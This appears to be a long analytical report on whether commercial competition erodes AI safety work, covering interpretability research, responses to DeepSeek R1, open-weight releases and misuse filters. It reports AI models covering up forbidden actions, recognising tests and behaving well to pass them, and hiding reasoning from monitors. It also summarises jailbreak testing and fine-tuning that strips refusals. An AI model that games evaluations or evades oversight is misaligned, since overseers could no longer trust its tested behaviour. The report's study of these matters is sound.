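Commercial incentives don't explain interpretability research as easily, because few customers would notice progress in it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive results attract technical staff and that understanding models better could eventually help companies improve them. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the topic's popularity may reflect one company's history and values.

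Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies may withhold research on robustness so that attackers can't learn from it, and the search missed some of Google DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems. The count covers a single period, so it can't show whether growing competition changed the mix of research.

More recent sources don't fill that gap. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) maps the field by research agenda instead of counting each company's papers. Anthropic lists 50 posts by its alignment team, 38 by the team that stress-tests its models' abilities and 35 by its interpretability team. The company still publishes a lot, but these totals mix work on current models with longer-term research.

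### Interpretability turns to the near term

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked mainly on a long-term project to understand neural networks completely. It tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce the models' behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had spent the past year moving towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

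Lindsey's reasons concern problems with current models. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

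The old project had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language was going better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model learns to turn its activations (the numbers it computes as it works) into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have captured much of their information.

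Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers also tried the method on a deliberately misaligned model. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect such models, though they thought Anthropic might be an exception. This work seems to have become useful for improving audits, so research that companies have little incentive to do can survive if a nearer-term safeguard comes to depend on it.

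Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activations into recognisable concepts. It had predicted that detectors built this way would work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly didn't.

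Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. On the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 percent. A research programme aimed only at future systems might have missed this fault in a test that Anthropic was already using.

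Both teams may have abandoned the older goal too early. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that understanding whole networks looks more feasible than researchers had feared. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the early image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's design made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret.

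Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but it has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Computing power and money for safety

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI never said what share Superalignment used. Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, because it covers all safety work, including work on current products. It is also a share of the computing power in use that week, while OpenAI's was a share of what it had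 secured by an earlier date.

One week's figure also can't show whether the safety share is growing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to change if AI developers coordinated to slow down. Those numbers also include figures on automated research and the oversight of AI agents, so the remark doesn't amount to an admission that competition holds down spending on safety. But if the safety share rose under such an agreement, that would be good evidence that competition had been keeping it low.

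Besides doing alignment work during its 2026 slowdown over its Astra model, OpenAI gave $7.5 million for outside alignment research to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI thinks companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue other approaches. This division of labour could protect conceptual, long-term work from the pressure of product launches, but it could also leave that work with a tiny share of the industry's resources.

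### Competition or a belief that powerful AI is near

Researchers might choose shorter projects even if their employer faced no rivals, because a result that takes ten years will come too late if very powerful AI arrives in two. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company had become about twice as fast at improving its models on well-specified tasks as it was a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. At twice the speed, a team that plans 18 months ahead may be preparing for models as advanced as those it would once have expected in three years.

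The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, is a useful comparison because it has no AI products to sell. It was once a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as intelligence and agency precisely enough to design safer systems. Delaney and colleagues note that the institute moved away from this research because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Commercial competition did not force that decision, so a belief that time is short can be enough to end a long-term project.

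In 2023, OpenAI gave the belief that AI far smarter than people could arrive within the decade as a reason to start the Superalignment team, so that belief doesn't explain what later happened to the team. If OpenAI still held it, the company would have had more reason to supply the chips, unless it had lost confidence in the research itself.

For the interpretability teams, the scientific reasons look stronger than the commercial ones. Google DeepMind's team described disappointing experiments, and Anthropic's team could point to faults in existing safety tests. Neither team announced that it was shrinking to make room for product work. But researchers may avoid ambitious projects because they expect little support. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post quoted the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who spends most of his time on measures that companies might adopt on a low budget. The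 commenter worried that much of the field had given up on fundamental science, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which could reduce the danger substantially even if nobody solves alignment completely.

Competition is also hard to separate from the belief that powerful AI is near, because competition is one reason AI is advancing so quickly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If the industry slowed down, some research that now looks too slow would become worth doing. Competition can therefore shorten researchers' horizons even at a company that never reduces their computing power.

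The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety could help distinguish between the two explanations. If researchers are changing direction because they expect powerful AI soon, that share should hold steady or rise as they take up more urgent work. It should fall if competition is crowding them out, because the company would be using the computing power for its next model instead.

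## How developers responded to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o3. Within a week, the release had alarmed investors and led OpenAI to publicly promise faster releases. Economists call this kind of event a natural experiment, because the pressure on a group of companies changes suddenly and researchers can compare what the companies did before and after. If competition erodes safeguards, some should have weakened soon after R1 appeared, starting with those that delay a release.

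### A cheap rival that anyone could download

DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. It released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. On its own service, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

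By the following weekend, DeepSeek had the top free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17 percent. NBC DFW put the loss in market value at close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company.

R1 was less of a technical surprise than the share prices suggest. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, which was roughly a year newer than the American models people compared it with. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much to train as those models (4 × 2) without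 beating the trend. The $6 million DeepSeek reported covered only one training run, while the company reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion.

As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a rival, but he did not deny that competition had grown. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. Anthropic had been tracking DeepSeek for more than a year and had taken notice of V3 in December. The experiment's starting date is therefore unclear, because the pressure on developers began before the January shock to investors and customers.

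### R1's own safeguards

R1 was easy to misuse. At the end of January, Cisco, which sells AI security products, published the results of a test it had run with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. An automated program took 50 harmful requests and searched for wordings that would make R1 comply. It succeeded with all 50, and the test cost less than $50. According to SecurityWeek, the attack worked 26 percent of the time on o1 and between 36 and 96 percent on the other models.

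In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to 12 percent of their test requests, compared with 1.2 percent for a trial version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested one of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, so the figure may not hold for R1 itself. Anthropic separately tested whether models would supply hard-to-find information about biological weapons. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", though he did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way.

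DeepSeek's researchers assessed R1 more favorably. In a revised version of their paper on the model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated its built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They considered the model much safer when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system, but anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without that system.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safeguards, but its test could not show this, and DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some support for both explanations. R1 had not undergone extensive safety training, but it also seemed substantially less safe than V3, so training a model to reason might itself weaken its refusals. The same study used R1 to write jailbreaks that then worked on models from Google and Meta, so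 one developer's weak safeguards can make another's less effective.

Bad publicity about safety did not stop people from downloading DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. DeepSeek's May update of R1 still complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The agency had a political brief (its announcement quotes the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates"), but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. DeepSeek has since trained its models to refuse more requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all their direct harmful requests, though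 simple attacks still defeated it almost every time.

### OpenAI's first moves

On the evening of the Nvidia crash, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. This is an unusually direct admission of competitive pressure for a chief executive. He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its existing research plans, as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

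OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. It charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, twice R1's prices but a small fraction of o1's, and let people with free accounts use a reasoning model for the first time. R1 may have influenced the price, but it didn't cut short the testing. OpenAI had announced in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and said it would ship in a couple of weeks. OpenAI published the system card on launch day (OpenAI, 2025).

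In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, BGR guessed that Altman had the full o3 in mind, but OpenAI didn't release that model until April. Deep Research, which OpenAI launched six days after Altman's post, is a better candidate. A rushed launch would explain the missing system card, but it is not known whether OpenAI moved the date.

R1 most clearly influenced how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. R1 displayed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI's reasoning models showed only an outline. Withholding the full reasoning had a commercial purpose, because rivals could use it to train their own models. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview also showed their reasoning. Both did so before R1, but R1 made the feature popular.

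In early February OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. It told TechRadar that users found this helpful for making decisions and that it built trust (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*). Some users accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. Others wanted more, because OpenAI showed a tidied account and kept the raw reasoning hidden. Competition increased transparency in this case, but only as far as customers were asking for it.

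### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's main public response was to call for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. In his essay, Amodei described export controls as "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He had made the same case a few weeks earlier, before R1 was released.

Amodei presented export controls as a way to give developers time for safeguards, though the controls are not themselves a safeguard on any model. He told ChinaTalk that if American companies were two years ahead, they might spend six months of that lead making their models safe, but that if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. Under the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard, a longer lead makes each day's delay less damaging.

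The weak point in this argument is that American companies also compete with one another. Even with a two-year lead over DeepSeek, Anthropic could still lose customers to OpenAI while running an extra month of tests. Amodei answered that a single law can bind all the American companies, whereas no one can impose a law on both the United States and China. But no American law required such tests in 2025. He also conceded that staying ahead would require some acceleration, which uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide.

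Anthropic's products changed little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, cost the same as its predecessor but let users read its reasoning. Amodei said that Anthropic competed mainly with whoever had strong models and that the release of R1's weights was mostly a red herring.

Google already had a model that showed its reasoning. On 4 February it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in March it released its next major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but published the model card late. Meta had been releasing its models' weights for years. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors on 29 January that the news about DeepSeek had strengthened his belief in open models and that the world's open standard ought to be American. Six months later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, because of the risks from superintelligence. By then OpenAI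 was moving toward opening more of its models.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

Within days of the Nvidia crash, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" in keeping its research closed, as TechTalks reported in *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release a reasoning model with open weights, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

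OpenAI then postponed the model twice. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* explains that the first delay, in June, followed an unexpected research advance and was unrelated to safety. In July, a week before the new launch date, Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late, in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

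When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it gave up the filters, user bans and post-release fixes it relies on for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that businesses may have to build their own versions of the protections in OpenAI's products.

OpenAI staff tried the attack themselves to find out how much damage an attacker could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained private copies of the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and then to do as well as possible in biology or hacking.

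The model's refusal rate was easy to reduce almost to zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. Making it more dangerous was harder. The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Training the model in hacking barely improved its hacking, and every model in the comparison failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

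Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with existing open models to estimate its marginal risk. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would increase the biological capabilities available to everyone only slightly, if at all. The comparison probably overstates the risk added by gpt-oss, because they had not retrained the rival models.

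Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in measuring risk this way. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the previous best, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise the score by 30 points. OpenAI's baseline moved even during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, then added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 when they came out. It reported that these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly raise the state of the art. Rivals' launches had therefore made OpenAI's release easier to justify. The baseline probably wasn't decisive in this case, because OpenAI also found that gpt-oss stayed below High in absolute terms.

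Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) commented on a draft of the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data and replaced an outdated virology test.

This was much better than what testers had described in April, when OpenAI was reportedly running such retraining tests only on older models. It also counts against the prediction that safeguards that delay a release weaken first. OpenAI still delayed the launch for safety tests, even though it was responding to a competitor and Chinese companies were releasing strong open models every few weeks.

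One reason may be that the delay did OpenAI little commercial harm. It was giving the model away, so waiting three weeks lost it little revenue, and its paid models remained months ahead, according to Phillips in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. The tests also mattered more than usual. Aidan Clark, who led the research, noted that "[t]his one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). If someone had used the model in an attack, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it or blamed anyone else.

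The finished model, gpt-oss-120b, also fits poorly with the prediction that protections for third parties weaken before those for customers. OpenAI had concentrated its extra testing on biological weapons and hacking, which mostly threaten third parties. But the model was worse than the company's o4-mini at following a business's rules. In one test, users tried to trick it into saying something the business had forbidden. These attempts failed 78 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that businesses could train it further.

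### How much R1 explains

The table sorts the changes by when they happened. The last column is a judgement about the evidence.

| When | What changed | Direction | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within weeks | OpenAI showed more of o3-mini's reasoning | Stronger | R1 |
| Within weeks | Meta and Google DeepMind published new or revised safety frameworks | Mixed | The Paris summit |
| Within weeks | OpenAI launched Deep Research without a system card | Weaker | Unclear, perhaps a hurried launch |
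| Within weeks | Google dropped its weapons pledge | Weaker | Unclear |
| March–April | Google published a card late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | Weaker | Unclear |
| April | OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework | Weaker | Rivalry in general |
| August | OpenAI gave up control of a model after release | Weaker | R1 and other open models |
| August | OpenAI tested a new model for malicious retraining | Stronger | A release it could not reverse |
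| No clear change | OpenAI published o3-mini's system card at launch | – | – |
| No clear change | American developers kept training their models to refuse dangerous requests | – | – |

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office, and within hours he revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The timing alone therefore can't show whether a company that relaxed a commitment that spring was reacting to R1, the new government or both.

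The Paris AI summit on 10 and 11 February could make R1's effect on safeguards look smaller than it was. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris meeting, so several did so in the weeks when R1 should have been doing the most harm. A developer could have published a longer policy while cutting corners internally.

Some of the erosion that people noticed in 2025 began before R1, including the hurried testing of GPT-4o and o1-preview. R1 may have made such habits harder to break.

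Comparing companies helps a little to separate the effect of R1 from that of the change of government. The change of government affected every American developer, whereas R1 most threatened OpenAI, which sold the most popular chatbot and the reasoning model that DeepSeek had matched. OpenAI responded the most, by showing more of its models' reasoning, giving free users access to o3-mini and releasing open weights. Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, changed much less. Google was less exposed than OpenAI but also let some of its safety commitments slip, which suggests that R1 affected products more than safety commitments.

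The refusals are the most surprising part of the result. DeepSeek had shown that a model could attract millions of users with hardly any protection against misuse, and American developers could have saved money and annoyed fewer customers by following it. Yet NIST still measured a gap of 94 percent to 8 percent in September. The agency hadn't run the same test in January, so it could have missed a small decline in American models' refusals, but they clearly did not fall to DeepSeek's level.

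## Safeguards against catastrophic misuse

The leading American developers strengthened their protections against misuse after DeepSeek's success, though they could have taken it as a reason to loosen them. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each launched a model with new safeguards against helping people make biological weapons.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are the hardest case for the prediction that protections for third parties weaken early. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the developer. The filters also use computing power that could serve customers, and they sometimes block biologists doing legitimate work.

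### How filters, monitoring and account checks work

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, browses the web and runs programs for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained it to reject every request for help with biological weapons, and to avoid giving detailed instructions for research that could serve either medicine or an attack. Clever prompts can still get around this training, so developers also put filters around the model.

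A filter is usually a second AI model, called a classifier, that screens the conversation and can block it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic describes how it defined forbidden uses, harmless uses, and borderline uses that might be acceptable. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained its classifiers on them. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything about biology and a slower reasoning model to check whether that content is safe to show. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

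Some attacks get through, so developers also search for them afterwards. This monitoring can use slower, more powerful classifiers than a live filter can, but it can't stop an answer the user has already received. At OpenAI, biological-threat experts review suspicious conversations. The company bans offenders, tries to catch them if they open new accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police.

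Companies can also use account checks to decide which customers get looser filters. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. OpenAI was building a similar programme for biodefence and life-science customers, but it would still block direct help with weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that an attacker would need the model's help many times. OpenAI estimated that causing harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, so one leaked answer matters little. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which it pays outsiders to report, and doesn't try to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

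### Computing power and wrongly refused questions

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the costs of two generations of its filters:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless queries wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Testers made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the second generation and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

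Anthropic first changed its filters to check questions and answers together instead of separately. This more than halved successful attacks but needed 50 percent more computing power. The company then added a first stage that uses little computing power and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing power but doesn't block the customer's request. The lightest part is a probe, developed from Anthropic's interpretability research, that reads internal activations the model already computes.

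The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). That is one query in 2,000, but the errors fall mostly on people who work in fields close to the forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the earlier filters wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of a set of easier chemistry questions and 26 percent of a harder set.

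OpenAI's reasoning monitor made similar mistakes. In a deliberately difficult test, about 35 percent of what it flagged was safe, and it missed about 16 percent of the dangerous material. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more threats.

An outside test in *BioFirewall* (2026) shows how much the burden varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38 percent of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence but flagged none of the toxins. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, on the ground that it contained invalid codes.

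The fall in computing cost matters a great deal under the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models and would bear 5 percent of the losses from a $100 billion disaster, or $5 billion. At the first generation's cost, filtering everything would pay only if it lowered the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 4.7 percentage points. At the second generation's cost, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. This calculation excludes the cost of losing customers because of refusals.

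### Three precautionary launches

None of the three developers had established that its model was dangerous enough to require the new protections.

| Launch | What the developer had found | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections | Live filters, monitoring, tighter security for the weights |
| 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Two-stage filter on all traffic, account bans |
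| 1 August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind found that the model had reached an early-warning level | Training and filters against dangerous answers, monitoring, account bans |

Anthropic's protections follow AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At first, the live filters covered only biological weapons.

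ASL-3 also requires protection against theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow anyone trying to copy the very large file of model weights. The filters are a cleaner test of the third-party prediction than these controls, which protect the public but also stop rivals from getting an expensive product for free.

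OpenAI had been preparing for more than a year. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the launch, reported that the company already used early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below its High threshold. OpenAI kept the full set for GPT-5's thinking model, which it also treated as High in biology.

At Google DeepMind, 15 internal and external experts tested whether Deep Think would help a poorly equipped attacker. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also reports that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. Its score for following instructions while staying safe was 9.9 percent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though that test covers many kinds of content besides weapons.

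Other developers did less. xAI had filters against biological and chemical weapons by August 2025, but a year later the Future of Life Institute found no procedure there that tied dangerous test results to release decisions. Meta had published a more detailed framework and was paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It had also released the weights of many models, which its filters couldn't cover. DeepSeek still hadn't published a safety framework. The institute gave xAI and DeepSeek failing grades overall, but those grades cover much more than misuse.

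### Dangers that left the frameworks

Developers protected against some catastrophic risks more than others. OpenAI's original framework tracked four kinds of danger: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category for dangers it still needs to understand better.

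OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and it must happen immediately or be impossible to undo. Propaganda fits these criteria poorly because it usually works slowly and its effects are hard to measure.

Oren Etzioni, founder of a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also quotes a safety researcher who found the change reasonable. Persuasion is hard to test before release, and the researcher thought usage rules could deal with it. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a research category.

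Competition doesn't explain this decision well. Google DeepMind faced the same rivals, yet five months later it announced a new threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). That November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among the four main risks.

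Liability may be part of the explanation. A developer would probably pay for little of the harm if its model swung an election, because it would be hard to prove that one company's model was responsible. A biological attack planned with a chatbot, however, could leave a record of conversations. But Google DeepMind's liability is no clearer than OpenAI's, so judgement must also have played a part.

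Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its framework in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave no explanation for the removal, but suggest it may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The revision also removed references to hacking, which the previous version had listed as an ability under assessment but not as a full risk category.

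Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built but withdrew its commitment to one it hadn't built. It had reserved the right to turn ASL-3 protections off if Claude Opus 4 proved less dangerous than feared. In its new framework, it promised to maintain at least those protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. But it turned a much more demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

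### Mythos and Fable

Six weeks after removing those references to hacking, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. Quartz (2026) reported in April that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card without making the model commercially available. The risks a developer lists in its framework can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

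On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Filters check requests for hacking and sensitive biology. When they detect a risky one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. Commercial pressure may have hastened the release, but better filters could also explain the timing.

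Anthropic's filters were noticeable to customers. Fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions switched to the older model, according to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Those sessions got a weaker answer, and Interconnects described the filters as seeming quite sensitive. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect abuse. Some of its most valuable customers thus gave up some privacy to protect outsiders, the opposite of what the third-party prediction would suggest.

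One of Fable's restrictions protects Anthropic itself by making the model less helpful for building advanced AI models, including products that would compete with Claude. Anthropic argued that unrestricted help could speed up the developers most willing to break its rules. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the restriction, which applies without the user being told. A developer that builds a filter to protect the public can also use the same technique against its rivals.

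### Why the filters survived

Regulation can't have forced the first steps, because Anthropic and OpenAI launched their protected models before the European rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and California's law came later still. The companies may have hoped to head off stricter laws, but Williams and Freund observe that the frameworks also became a foundation for rules in California, New York and Europe. Those rules now make it harder to abandon the protections altogether, though perhaps not to weaken them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has written a separate document to meet its legal duties.

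Reputation gave developers another reason to act. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent a "significant step". More importantly, a mass-casualty attack traced to a chatbot could ruin its developer even if no court awarded damages. A famous company with a large business has more to lose, which may help explain why DeepSeek did less.

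Staff conviction probably mattered too. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old framework rewarded delay in declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration triggered expensive duties. A company trying to avoid those costs would have waited for proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic acted early, saying it wanted to have the protections ready before they were necessary and to improve them through use.

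The filters' low overhead better explains why Anthropic kept them than why it adopted them. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the filters months before it announced the version that added only 1 percent overhead. At launch, the company already expected the overhead to be moderate, and the filters covered only one model at first.

Rivals copying each other's safeguards explains less than the launch dates suggest. OpenAI's launch came about two months after Anthropic's, but OpenAI had started work long before. Their models were also reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time, so each company could have been reacting to its own test results. Still, a developer risks less by adding filters if its closest competitors have them. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost is comparable.

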